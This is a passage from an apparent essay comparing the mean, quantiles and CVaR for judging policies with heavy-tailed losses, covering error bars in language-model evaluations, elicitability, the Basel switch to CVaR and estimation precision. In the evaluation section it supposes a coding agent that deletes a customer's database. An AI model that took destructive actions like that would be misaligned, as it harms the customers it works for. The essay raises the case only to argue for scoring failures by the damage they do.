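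The example works because a logarithm gives near-total ruin enormous weight, however unlikely. Over tens of thousands of rounds, B would almost certainly ruin the player too, so the growth rate is a better guide to endless play than to three rounds.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, is harsher, arguing that Peters's programme has produced few testable predictions. He also shows that in a standard problem of dividing money between a safe and a risky asset, maximizing growth gives the same answer as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. That corresponds to a risk aversion of 1 on the usual scale. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 should put a third as much into the risky asset.

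Both sides therefore average something other than money. They disagree about whether the choice of what to average depends on how gambles repeat or on the preferences of the person choosing. Where losses compound, an evaluator can report the mean change in the logarithm of wealth and satisfy both Peters and an economist who assumes logarithmic utility. The mean of final wealth would mislead nearly everyone who takes such gambles alone.

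### Error bars in AI evaluation

Tests of language models mostly report averages, usually the share of questions answered correctly, and often with no measure of uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imagined set. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normal, so a 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

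Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, so the scores on those questions are not independent. Miller recommends standard errors that account for this clustering. On one reading benchmark, doing so raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. To compare two models, he recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both.

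Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluations need error bars, but they object to computing them this way when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations where the true accuracy was known, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained it only 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, the interval's width is zero, as is the standard error for 200 clean runs of the risky policy.

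They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods put the lower end at about 84%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) deals with using earlier results to plan the precision of such tests.

Because these benchmark scores lie between 0 and 1, they cannot be heavy-tailed. But every failure counts the same, so a coding agent loses one point whether it leaves a task unfinished or deletes the customer's database. An evaluator who scores failures by the damage they cause can no longer use the Wilson interval, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, and has to check Miller's condition that the variance is finite.

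## The case for reporting quantiles

The 99% quantile is the loss that a policy exceeds, on average, once in a hundred runs. An operator can compare it with a budget or a safety limit without knowing the rest of the distribution. It is also finite for every loss distribution. For a Pareto loss with α = 0.9, which is within the range that Albrecher and Beirlant report for marine liability claims, the mean is infinite but the 99% quantile is 167.

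Reporting quantiles also avoids having to choose a utility function. As Gneiting notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), any increasing transformation of the losses transforms their quantiles in the same way. If an operator counts every loss as its square, the 99% quantile of the α = 1.5 Pareto loss goes from 21.5 to 464, but the ranking of policies by their 99% quantiles stays the same.

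### Estimating and bounding a quantile

To estimate a quantile, the evaluator sorts the losses. With 1,000 runs, the usual estimate of the 99% quantile is the 990th loss in increasing order, which is the 11th largest. If the largest loss were 5 million instead of 500, this estimate would stay the same, while the average would rise by about 5,000.

If losses vary continuously, an evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for the 99% quantile whatever the shape of the distribution. Each run has a 1% chance of exceeding the true quantile, so the number of runs that do so in a test of 1,000 follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. The chance that at least five runs exceed the quantile is 97%, and if they do, the fifth-largest loss is above it. The chance that no more than 15 exceed it is 95%, and in that case the 16th-largest loss is at or below it. The evaluator can therefore report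 the range between these two losses with more than 90% confidence. For the example loss, that range typically runs from about 16 to 36.

A shorter test can still give an upper bound if the evaluator uses the largest loss. One run stays at or below the p-quantile with probability p, so all n independent runs do so with probability p^n. The largest loss therefore exceeds the quantile with probability 1 − p^n. Setting this to at least 95% gives

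n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p).

An evaluator needs 299 independent runs to be 95% confident that the largest loss exceeds the 99% quantile, 2,995 runs for the 99.9% quantile and 29,956 for the 99.99% quantile. In general, the number is about 3/(1 − p) for the p-quantile. If many runs can end in exactly the same loss, the guarantee is that the largest loss equals or exceeds the quantile. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits* recommends the same formula for deciding whether people can return to a decontaminated building.

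Because the bound assumes so little, it is loose. In 299-run tests of the example loss, the largest loss is typically about 57 and exceeds 200 in one test in ten, while the true quantile is 21.5. The guarantee also requires the test runs to be independent and to come from the same conditions as deployment.

### Matching the level to the scale of deployment

A policy's loss will exceed its 99% quantile about once in 100 runs but about 100 times in 10,000, so an operator planning 10,000 runs needs to know about much rarer losses. For a deployment of N runs, a natural choice is the 1 − 1/N quantile, which the loss will exceed once on average. Bounding that quantile takes about 3N test runs.

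Some operators will want to know a loss that the policy will probably never exceed. To keep the chance of exceeding it at least once in N deployed runs to 5%, they need the quantile at a level of about 1 − 0.05/N, which requires about 58 times as many test runs as deployed runs. For 1,000 deployed runs, they need the 99.995% quantile and about 58,400 test runs.

Most tests have fewer runs than the deployments they are meant to inform. If a test of n runs and a deployment of N runs take place under the same conditions, each run is equally likely to produce the largest loss. The probability that the deployment produces a loss larger than any in the test is therefore N/(n + N). For a test of 1,000 runs and a deployment of 10,000, that probability is 91%. Estimating losses that rare requires extrapolating beyond the test data.

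Engineers who run large computer systems routinely report response times as percentiles, which are quantiles. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more on 1% of requests. Its mean response time could be as low as 20 milliseconds. But a web search may need answers from 100 such servers and has to wait for the slowest. If the servers are slow independently of each other, all 100 are quick with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of searches take at least a second. With 2,000 servers, almost one search in five is slow even if each server is slow only once in 10,000 requests.

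By the same calculation, each of 100 servers has to be quick 99.99% of the time for 99% of searches to be quick. *Tail Scale*, a post by a practising engineer, warns that every service in a system can meet its percentile target while a substantial share of users still wait too long.

Dean and Barroso also give measurements from a real Google service. The 99th percentile of response time was 10 milliseconds for a single server's answer and 140 milliseconds for all the answers to a request. Waiting for only the fastest 95% of answers reduced this to 70 milliseconds. In another system, sending a second copy of any request that had gone unanswered for 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th percentile from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and added only 2% more requests. A far quantile is practical to monitor in a busy service because there are enough requests to estimate it directly, but few policy tests have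 enough data to do this.

### Scoring a forecast of a quantile

An evaluator may want to know which of two estimates of the same quantile is better, perhaps one from a simulator and one from a statistical model. Nobody observes the true quantile, so the comparison has to use a score that depends only on the estimate and the losses that occur. A measure is elicitable if there is a score whose expected value is lowest when the estimate equals the true value, and only then. Squared error has this property for the mean, and absolute error for the median.

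For a quantile at level p, the usual score is the pinball loss. If x is the forecast and L the observed loss, the score is

p × (L − x) when L is above x, and (1 − p) × (x − L) otherwise.

At the 99% level, each unit of underestimate adds 99 times as much to the score as a unit of overestimate. Raising the forecast x slightly adds 1 − p per unit to the score on runs with losses at or below x and subtracts p per unit on runs with losses above it. The average score therefore changes by P(L ≤ x) − p per unit. This change is negative below the true quantile and positive above it, so the average score is lowest at the quantile.

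For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, forecasting the 99% quantile of 21.5 gives an average score of 0.616. Forecasting 5.33, the 99% quantile of the narrower normal distribution in the earlier comparison, gives 0.890, and forecasting the CVaR of 64.6 gives 0.865.

The pinball loss also works well with heavy tails. The scores of two forecasts differ by no more than the distance between the forecasts, however large the loss on a run. The average score difference therefore has a finite variance and an ordinary standard error, even if the mean loss is infinite. If we compare two forecasts of a mean by squared error, the score difference grows in proportion to the loss, so the comparison converges as slowly as the sample average.

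Gneiting proves that CVaR is not elicitable. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, any mixture of them must have it too, because a forecast that minimizes the average score under both distributions also minimizes it under the mixture. Suppose policy A always loses 10, while policy B loses 20 on 2.5% of runs and nothing otherwise. Both have a 95% CVaR of 10. If the operator tosses a fair coin before each run to choose the policy, 1.25% of runs lose 20 and half lose 10. The worst 5% then lose 12.5 on average, so the mixture has a higher CVaR than either policy.

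### Kou and Peng's theorem and median shortfall

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, asked which measures of risk are elicitable and also satisfy five axioms from economics:

- The measure depends only on the distribution of the loss.
- A loss that is never larger than another does not have a higher risk.
- The risk of a certain loss is proportional to its size.
- Capping an unbounded loss at higher and higher limits gives values that approach the risk of the uncapped loss.
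- If three losses always rise and fall together, averaging two of them with the third, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is riskier.

For losses that are never negative, every measure that satisfies these axioms has the form

∫ h(P(L > x)) dx, taken from 0 to infinity,

up to a constant factor. This is the area formula for the mean with a function h applied to the probabilities, where h rises from 0 to 1. The mean uses h(u) = u. A quantile uses an h that jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 1 − p, and CVaR an h that rises in a straight line to 1 at that point and then stays there. Kou and Peng prove that only quantiles and the mean are elicitable within this class. Anyone who accepts the axioms and wants an elicitable measure of the tail must therefore use a quantile.

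The result depends on the axioms. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) considers expectiles, which minimize a version of squared error that penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. Expectiles are elicitable and, at suitable levels, never assign a combined loss more risk than the total assigned to its parts. But they violate the last axiom, and they don't measure how often the policy's losses exceed a given amount.

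Kou and Peng proposed median shortfall, the median loss among the worst 1 − p of runs, as an alternative to the CVaR that banking regulators were planning to adopt. Half of those runs lose more than this, so median shortfall is the quantile at level (1 + p)/2. At the 99% level it is the 99.5% quantile, which is 34.2 for the example loss, about half the CVaR of 64.6.

The other main argument for quantiles is robustness. In *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, Kou, Peng and Heyde argue that a measure a regulator imposes should change little when the data or the model change slightly. Otherwise, two banks with the same investments could face very different capital requirements because they chose different models. There is often too little data to tell which model is right. In *Risk Measures*, He, Kou and Peng (2022) cite evidence that even 5,000 observations, about 20 years of daily returns,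 are often too few to distinguish an exponential tail from a power law. They also note that a single corrupted record can make an estimate of CVaR arbitrarily large, whereas about 1% of the records must be corrupted to do the same to a 99% quantile.

Kou and Peng tested how the choice of model affects estimates of tail risk, using daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1980 to 2012. They fitted two models that differed only in the distribution of daily shocks, which was normal in one and a heavier-tailed Student-t in the other. For a $1 million portfolio, switching to the Student-t raised the estimated 99% CVaR by $4,317, or 18%, and the 99% median shortfall by $3,070, or 14%. The increase in CVaR was more than twice the increase in median shortfall at the 97% level, but only 29% larger at 99.5%. Median shortfall is therefore more robust to the choice of model,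 but its advantage shrinks at high levels, where evaluators need it most.

Robustness to corrupted records also matters less in a policy test than in a bank, because an evaluator who sees an enormous loss can usually inspect the run, and often repeat it, to check for a recording error. If the loss was real, it may be the most useful result of the test.

Kou and Peng give another reason not to be too sensitive to extremes. Someone who goes for a walk has a tiny chance of dying in a traffic accident. If that loss counts as infinite, the CVaR of going out is infinite too, and by that measure the person should never leave home. The median shortfall is finite, so it avoids this conclusion. A bounded utility would also avoid it, without ignoring the accident.

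### Scoring CVaR together with a quantile

In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) weakened the argument from elicitability. No score works for CVaR alone, but they proved that there are scores for forecasts of the quantile and CVaR as a pair, provided the loss distribution has a finite mean and a unique quantile at the chosen level.

To see how such a score works, let v be the forecast of the quantile and c the forecast of CVaR, and define

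Z = v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − p).

The average of Z is lowest when v is the true quantile, and this minimum is the CVaR. When CVaR is positive, one score in Fissler and Ziegel's family is Z/c + ln c. For any fixed c, the average score is lowest when v is the true quantile. With that v, the average score is lowest when c equals the average of Z, which is the true CVaR.

He and colleagues object that a joint score can rank the worse forecast of CVaR higher. In their example, a bank's losses are normal with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the 97.5% quantile is 0.460 and the CVaR is 0.838. One forecaster gives the correct quantile but a CVaR that is too low, and the other gives the correct CVaR but a quantile that is too low by the same percentage. The score they examine ranks the first forecaster higher even when that forecaster's CVaR is 45% too low. They also find that errors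 in CVaR hardly change this score when the bank is 15 times as large.

Both results depend on the choice of joint score. The score Z/c + ln c ranks the second forecaster higher in the example, whether the error is 10% or 45%. A change of units adds the same constant to every forecast's score, so the ranking doesn't depend on the size of the bank either. But no joint score always ranks the better CVaR forecast higher. If one did, fixing v would turn it into a score for CVaR alone, and no such score exists. A practical solution is to give both forecasters the same good estimate of the quantile, so that their forecasts differ only in CVaR.

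Elicitability matters only for comparing forecasts. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agree with earlier authors that testing whether a single estimate is correct does not require it. Quantiles are still easier to test because the evaluator only has to count the losses that exceed the estimate. If a 99% quantile is correct, about 10 of the next 1,000 independent runs should exceed it, and the chance that 16 or more will is less than 5%. For CVaR, He and colleagues found no equally direct test.

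### Choosing a level that flatters a policy

One serious objection to quantiles is that the choice of level can decide which policy looks best. At the 95% level, the quantile is 7.4 for the α = 1.5 Pareto loss and 16.1 for the wider of the two normal distributions in the earlier comparison. The two quantiles are equal at 99%, and at 99.9% the Pareto quantile is more than three times the normal one. A developer would therefore prefer to report the level that favors their own policy, which is 95% for the Pareto policy and 99.9% for the normal one.

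The effect is stronger when a policy has only a few possible outcomes. The risky policy's quantile is a gain of 1 at every level up to 99.9% and a loss of 2,000 at every level above that. Median shortfall has the same problem because it is also a quantile. Fixing the level before the test, based on the planned number of deployed runs, prevents a developer from choosing it to suit the results, but the quantile still doesn't reflect the size of the losses beyond it.

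### Combining the quantiles of parts

The other objection is that the quantiles of individual losses do not determine the quantile of their total. Each of the two substations had a 99% quantile of 0, but the 99% quantile for the pair was 100 when the failures were independent.

He and his colleagues reply that such examples usually stop working when the quantile level is raised slightly. At 99.5%, each substation has a quantile of 100 and so does the pair, which is less than the sum of 200. They also cite results showing that, for many heavy-tailed losses with a finite mean, the quantile of a total is no larger than the sum of the separate quantiles if the level is high enough. For two independent Pareto losses, quantiles far in the tail of the total are about 2^(1/α) times those of one loss, while adding the separate quantiles gives a factor of 2. The factor for the total is 1.59 when α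 is 1.5 but 2.38 when α is 0.8, so the sum is too low when the mean is infinite. An evaluator who knows only the quantiles of the parts cannot tell whether the level is high enough.

The parts' quantiles can be combined safely if they are taken at a higher level. If each of k parts exceeds its own limit with probability at most ε, then at least one does so with probability at most kε, even if the parts tend to fail together. The sum of the parts' quantiles at level 1 − ε is therefore an upper bound on the total's quantile at level 1 − kε. With 100 parts, the 99.99% quantiles of the parts give a bound on the 99% quantile of the whole. Establishing each part's 99.99% quantile takes about 30,000 test runs of that part, so testing the whole system, where possible, usually takes less work.

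### Reporting several levels or the whole curve

Reporting several quantiles leaves less room to choose a flattering one. The quantiles can still be scored together by adding up the pinball losses at each level. Fissler and Ziegel show that, under some technical conditions, every valid score for a set of quantiles is a sum of scores of this kind, one for each quantile. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) extends the counting test to several quantiles by checking how many losses exceed each one, and treats this as an indirect test of CVaR.

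When losses are heavy-tailed, the average of a few quantiles beyond the chosen level is a poor approximation of CVaR, which averages all of them. For the example loss, the quantiles at 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75% average 34, about half the 99% CVaR.

The evaluator can also plot the whole curve, showing the fraction of runs that exceeded each loss x. With logarithmic scales on both axes, a Pareto tail appears as a straight line with slope −α, and a reader can look up any level that the test covers. But the uncertainty is much larger if the evaluator wants a guarantee for every point at once. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a 95% confidence band for the whole curve extends 4.3 percentage points on either side after 1,000 runs. The band gives no upper bound on any quantile above about the 95.7% level, whereas the fifth-largest loss from the same test gives one for the 99% quantile.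 It therefore makes sense to choose a few levels in advance, report a separate bound for each, and include the curve to show the losses between and beyond those levels.

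## The case for reporting the average of the worst outcomes

The risky policy's 99% quantile is a gain of 1 whether the rare loss is 2,000 or 2 million. Among the worst 1% of runs, one in ten loses 2,000 and the rest gain 1, so the 99% CVaR is a loss of about 199. If the rare loss were 2 million, the CVaR would be a loss of about 200,000.

CVaR can also distinguish policies that have the same mean. A policy that always loses 3 has a 99% CVaR of 3, while one that loses 3,000 once in 1,000 runs and nothing otherwise has a 99% CVaR of 300.

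### Losses just past the reported level

Because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it, a developer can sometimes improve it by making those losses worse. Suppose a power line overloads on 2% of runs. One switching policy immediately cuts off some customers, for a loss of 50 each time. A second policy waits, because most overloads pass without harm, but on 0.9% of runs the overload spreads and the loss is 5,000. The 99% quantile is 50 for the first policy and 0 for the second, while the 99% CVaR is 50 for the first and 4,500 for the second.

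If a person or a learning algorithm keeps adjusting a policy to lower its 99% quantile, the policy will move towards waiting, even if the developer does not intend to deceive anyone.

Traders can do the same thing deliberately. Yamai and Yoshiba's *Comparative analyses of expected shortfall and value-at-risk under market stress* describes a trade that it credits to the economist Jon Danielsson. It uses put options, which pay their holder the amount by which a price falls below an agreed level. Suppose a trader owns a share worth 100, and the 99% quantile of the loss is 20. The trader buys a put that pays out below 90, and covers the cost by selling four cheaper puts that pay out below 80. As long as the price stays at 80 or above, the trader loses at most 10, so the 99% quantile falls from 20 to 10. But if the price drops to 60, the trader loses 90 instead of 40.

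The trader has to sell more puts than they buy to increase the largest losses. Yamai and Yoshiba mention buying one put and selling one, but this would make those losses slightly smaller. Yamai and Yoshiba also cite the finance scholar Philippe Jorion on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998. Jorion compared the payoffs of the fund's strategy to those of selling options.

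A quantile can also fall when risks become more concentrated, without anyone manipulating it. Yamai and Yoshiba take an example from work by Lucas and colleagues on a very large bond portfolio in which defaults depend partly on a common factor, such as the state of the economy. If each bond has a 1% chance of default and this dependence is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, their formula gives a 95% quantile of 5.0% of the bonds. Raising the dependence to 0.9 lowers the quantile to 2.6%, although mass defaults become much more likely. The 95% CVaR rises from about 12% to about 19%.

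Danielsson and Zhou (2016) argue for the quantile in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, but they accept that CVaR is harder to manipulate, because a trader has to change the whole tail and not just one point on it.

CVaR has a weaker version of the same problem, because an average can hide a very large loss if it is rare enough. A policy that loses 100 on 1% of runs has a 99% CVaR of 100, and so does one that loses 10,000 on 0.01% of runs. Yamai and Yoshiba give an example of two portfolios with the same expected payoff. The first never loses more than half its value and the second can lose three quarters, yet the first has the higher 99% CVaR. Someone who considers a loss of 10,000 more than 100 times as bad as a loss of 100 has to build that into the losses before averaging them, just as with the mean.

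The level still matters for CVaR, though less than for a quantile. At the 95% level, the Pareto loss with α = 1.5 has a lower quantile than the wider normal distribution but already has a higher CVaR (22.1 against 19.4). At the 90% level, the normal distribution has both the higher quantile and the higher CVaR (17.0 against 13.9).

### Coherence and the two loans

In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk, and called any measure that meets them coherent:

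- If one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no higher.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
- The risk of a total is no higher than the sum of the risks of its parts.

The last condition is known as subadditivity. Quantiles meet the other three but not this one.

Suppose two loans default independently, each with a 4% chance, and a default counts as a loss of 1. Each loan has a 95% quantile of 0, because it is repaid 96% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the two defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the 95% quantile for the pair is 1. A bank that sets aside money equal to the quantile would therefore set aside nothing if it assessed the loans separately, but the full amount of one loan if it assessed them together.

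For a single loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it does not. The 95% CVaR is therefore 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. For the pair, both loans default 0.16% of the time, and the other 4.84% of the worst outcomes contain one default each. The CVaR is

(0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.03.

This is less than 1.6, the sum of the separate CVaRs. If the loans always defaulted together, the pair would lose 2 with a 4% chance, and its CVaR would be exactly 1.6. As with the two substations, the quantile for the pair would drop to 0, even though defaulting together is the more dangerous case.

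CVaR is subadditive because, in the worst 5% of outcomes for the pair of loans, the average loss on each loan cannot exceed the average in that loan's own worst 5%. The pair's average loss in those outcomes is therefore at most the sum of the two loans' CVaRs.

If a policy controls several parts of a system, an evaluator can test each part separately and add up the CVaRs. The sum is an upper limit on the CVaR of the whole system, however often failures coincide. To get such a guarantee with quantiles, the evaluator has to test every part at a much higher level.

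But the limit can be very loose. For 100 independent loans of this kind, the separate CVaRs add up to 80, while the 95% CVaR of the whole portfolio is about 8.5. An evaluator who doesn't know how the loans' defaults are related can't set a tighter limit, because 80 would be correct if all the loans defaulted together.

Subadditivity also does not help when the tail index α is 1 or less, because the mean loss and CVaR at every level are then infinite. CVaR is still subadditive, but an evaluator cannot use it to compare two such policies, even if one policy's losses are always ten times the other's.

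### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding the quantile first and then averaging the losses beyond it. In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that does both at once:

CVaR_p = the minimum over v of v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / (1 − p).

The expression inside the minimum is the average of the quantity Z that Fissler and Ziegel's joint scores use. Raising v slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(L > v)/(1 − p) times that amount, because only losses above v contribute to the second term. The two effects cancel when P(L > v) equals 1 − p, so the minimum is reached when v is the quantile. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst losses exceed the quantile, and adding the quantile gives the average of those losses.

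For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, E[max(L − v, 0)] is 2/√v when v is at least 1, so at the 99% level the expression is v + 200/√v. It is 73.2 at v = 10, 78.3 at v = 50, and lowest at v = 21.5, where it is 64.6. The minimum, 64.6, is the CVaR from the first comparison of the Pareto and normal distributions, and 21.5 is the quantile from that comparison.

The formula is useful for optimization because it turns the choice of a low-CVaR policy into a single minimization, over v and the policy's settings together. Suppose an operator divides the load on a grid among several lines, and has 1,000 simulated scenarios in which the loss is a weighted sum of the shares. For each scenario i, the operator introduces a number u_i that must be at least 0 and at least the loss minus v, and then minimizes

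v + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_1000) / (1,000 × (1 − p)).

Because all the terms and constraints are linear, standard software can solve this as a linear program, even with many thousands of scenarios. More generally, if the loss in every scenario is a convex function of the settings (one that curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl), the expression to minimize is convex too. Settings that no small change can improve are then the best overall. The quantile, however, can have many separate low points as the settings vary, so a search may stop at a poor one.

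The loss of a neural network policy is not a convex function of its parameters, so researchers who train such policies on CVaR lose this guarantee. They are still minimizing an average, which they can estimate from batches of simulated runs. But only runs with losses above v contribute to the second term, so at the 99% level, about 99 runs in 100 provide little information about how to improve the policy.

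### The Basel Committee's switch to CVaR

The most prominent institution to adopt CVaR is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Under its earlier rules, banks that used their own models of trading losses had to calculate a 99% quantile. The Committee replaced this with a 97.5% CVaR in a framework it adopted in 2016 and finalized in 2019.

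The lower level keeps the requirement about the same when losses are normal, since the 97.5% CVaR is then only 0.5% higher than the 99% quantile. For heavy tails, Danielsson and Zhou give the ratio of the two, far enough out in the tail, as

(α / (α − 1)) × 2.5^(−1/α).

This ratio is 1.04 for α = 5 and 1.11 for α = 3. They conclude that the measures are equally informative in most cases, because a bank could multiply its quantile by a constant slightly above 1.

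That argument works only if the tail follows a power law with a known α. The ratio is 1.63 for the example loss with α = 1.5. An evaluator couldn't detect the risky policy's rare loss from any multiple of the 99% quantile. In the grid example, the 99% quantile of the waiting policy is 0, so every multiple of it is 0. An evaluator who suspects that policies differ in tail shape can't use one constant for all of them.

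Adoption has been slow. The standards were due to take effect in January 2022, but by the end of September 2025 just under 40% of 27 member jurisdictions had them in force, according to the Basel Committee (2025). Canada and Japan are among them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date in the European Union, with three years of temporary relief for banks. The Commission expects the United Kingdom to introduce the rules for banks' own models in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules.

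Even where the standards apply, many banks don't calculate the new CVaR for this purpose. They can instead choose a standardized method specified by regulators. Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose this method, as Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. The European Commission describes the worldwide use of internal models under the new rules as very limited. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect a planned reform to increase that use only slightly.

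The obstacles that the Commission describes have little to do with CVaR itself. To include a source of risk in its model in the normal way, a bank must find enough verifiable prices for it over 12 months. Each trading desk must also pass a test of how well its model explains its actual profits and losses, and the Commission says that desks can fail this test even when the model has no clear defect. The slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against CVaR. The Committee's decision is also only weak evidence for it, because, according to Danielsson and Zhou, the Committee gave little justification for the change beyond CVaR's theoretical advantages in the tail.

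### The cost in precision

An estimate of CVaR is usually less precise than one of the quantile because it depends on the size of the largest losses. Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, found that CVaR needs a larger sample to be estimated as accurately as the quantile. Danielsson and Zhou calculated how much less precise the CVaR estimate is when the tail follows a power law and the observations are independent.

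Their estimate of CVaR is the average of the losses beyond the estimated quantile. Let k be the number of losses beyond the quantile, which is (1 − p)n for n runs. Divide each estimate by the true value, so that 1 is a perfect result. In large samples, the variance of this ratio is approximately

1 / (α²k) for the quantile, and

2(α − 1) / (α²(α − 2)k) for CVaR.

At the same level, the variance for CVaR is 2(α − 1)/(α − 2) times the variance for the quantile. When α is 3, this factor is 4, so CVaR's standard error is twice the quantile's and the evaluator needs four times as many runs to match the quantile's precision. When α is 2.5, the evaluator needs six times as many.

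The Basel rules reduce this disadvantage by using a lower level for CVaR, 97.5% instead of 99%. The worst 2.5% of outcomes contain 2.5 times as many observations as the worst 1%, which changes the factor to 4(α − 1)/(5(α − 2)). This equals 1 when α is 6, so the 97.5% CVaR is harder to estimate than the 99% quantile when the tail is heavier than that and easier when it is lighter. At α = 3, the standard error of the CVaR is about 26% larger than that of the quantile.

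The standard error formula for CVaR holds only when α is above 2. At or below 2, the CVaR estimate has infinite variance because it averages losses that themselves have infinite variance. The formula for the quantile has no such limit. For the example loss with α = 1.5, a test of 1,000 runs estimates the 99% quantile with a relative standard error of about 21%, but the standard error of the CVaR estimate is infinite.

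The estimate of CVaR still converges if α is between 1 and 2, but slowly. The losses beyond the quantile follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, so a 99% CVaR from 1,000 runs is about as reliable as a mean from ten. Like the mean, it tends to come out too low. In a 1,000-run test of the example loss, the average of the ten largest losses is typically around 50, while the true CVaR is 64.6. To be as accurate as an average of 30 normal observations, the 99% CVaR needs roughly 45,000 runs, compared with about 450 for the mean.

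Large-sample formulas can be inaccurate in small samples, so Danielsson and Zhou also ran simulations. They drew 10 million samples of each size from Student-t distributions, whose true quantile and CVaR are known, and divided each estimate by the true value. The table gives the range containing the middle 99% of these ratios.

| Tail index α | Observations | 99% quantile | 97.5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
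| 2.5 | 300 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.54 to 2.64 |
| 2.5 | 2,500 | 0.82 to 1.28 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.65 to 2.16 | 0.60 to 2.14 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 0.84 to 1.23 | 0.82 to 1.31 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.69 to 1.85 | 0.66 to 1.73 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.86 to 1.19 | 0.86 to 1.20 |

The larger sample corresponds to ten years of daily returns, but at α = 2.5 it can still give a CVaR estimate that is 22% too low or 48% too high. With 300 observations, both the CVaR and the quantile are very uncertain. If the estimate is 100, the true value could be anywhere from about 38 to 185 for the CVaR and from about 41 to 164 for the quantile.

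The difference between the measures is therefore smaller than the uncertainty in either. At α = 4 with 300 observations, CVaR was more precise than the quantile. The average CVaR estimate was within 1% of the true value in all these cases, whereas the average quantile estimate was 7% to 11% too high with 300 observations.

Because the errors are so lopsided, Danielsson and Zhou recommend reporting both ends of the confidence interval, not just a standard error. They also warn that switching to CVaR can lower a bank's estimated risk. At α = 3, the 97.5% CVaR should be 11% higher than the 99% quantile, but with 300 observations the estimates differed by only 3% on average. For somewhat lighter tails, the estimated CVaR was lower than the estimated quantile.

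### Results from stock returns

Danielsson and Zhou then repeated the comparison with daily returns on 7,686 US stocks from 1926 to 2014, cut into separate samples of 600, 1,000 or 5,000 days. They did not know the true quantile or CVaR of any stock, so they used a bootstrap to estimate the standard errors. For each sample, they repeated the following procedure 5,000 times: they drew blocks of 200 consecutive days at random, joined them into a new sample of the original length, and recalculated both measures.

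The results only partly matched the theory. In the 600-day samples, the relative standard error of CVaR was on average 0.91 times that of the quantile, and it was larger in only 29% of samples. The average ratio was 0.96 for 1,000 days and 1.01 for 5,000 days. Even in the 5,000-day samples, CVaR had the larger relative standard error only 45% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that stock returns are not very heavy-tailed. Danielsson and Zhou infer an α of about 4 from the average ratio of CVaR to the quantile in the longest samples. For that α, their formula predicts a standard error only 10% larger for CVaR than for the quantile, and their simulations at α = 4 showed that this difference can reverse in small samples.

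The bootstrap is also a weak test of the theory. A 600-day sample contains only three blocks of 200 days, so the estimated standard errors are rough. The bootstrap also can't account for losses outside the sample, which affects CVaR more than the quantile. The stock data therefore suggest that using CVaR instead of the quantile loses little precision when α is near 4, but they provide no evidence about losses with infinite variance, such as the Danish fire claims.

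### Precision against relevance

A defender of CVaR can accept these results and reply that an imprecise estimate of the relevant quantity may be more useful than a precise estimate of something else. For example, almost any test estimates the risky policy's 99% quantile without error, as a gain of 1, but that estimate does not help anyone decide whether to use the policy.

In a test of 1,000 runs, the usual estimate of the 99% CVaR is the average of the ten worst. About 37% of such tests contain no disaster, and the estimate is then a gain of 1. Another 37% contain exactly one, which gives the true value of 199. The rest contain two or more and give an estimate of at least 399. The estimate is therefore very unreliable, but 63% of tests reveal a serious problem. The quantile would reveal it only if at least 11 of the 1,000 runs were disasters, which almost never happens.

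The precision an evaluator needs also depends on how much the policies differ. The example Pareto loss and the wider normal distribution have the same 99% quantile but very different CVaRs. With 1,000 runs of each, the estimated 99% CVaR is higher for the Pareto loss in about 98% of tests, even though the Pareto loss has infinite variance. The estimated 99% quantile is higher for the Pareto loss in slightly less than half of the tests.

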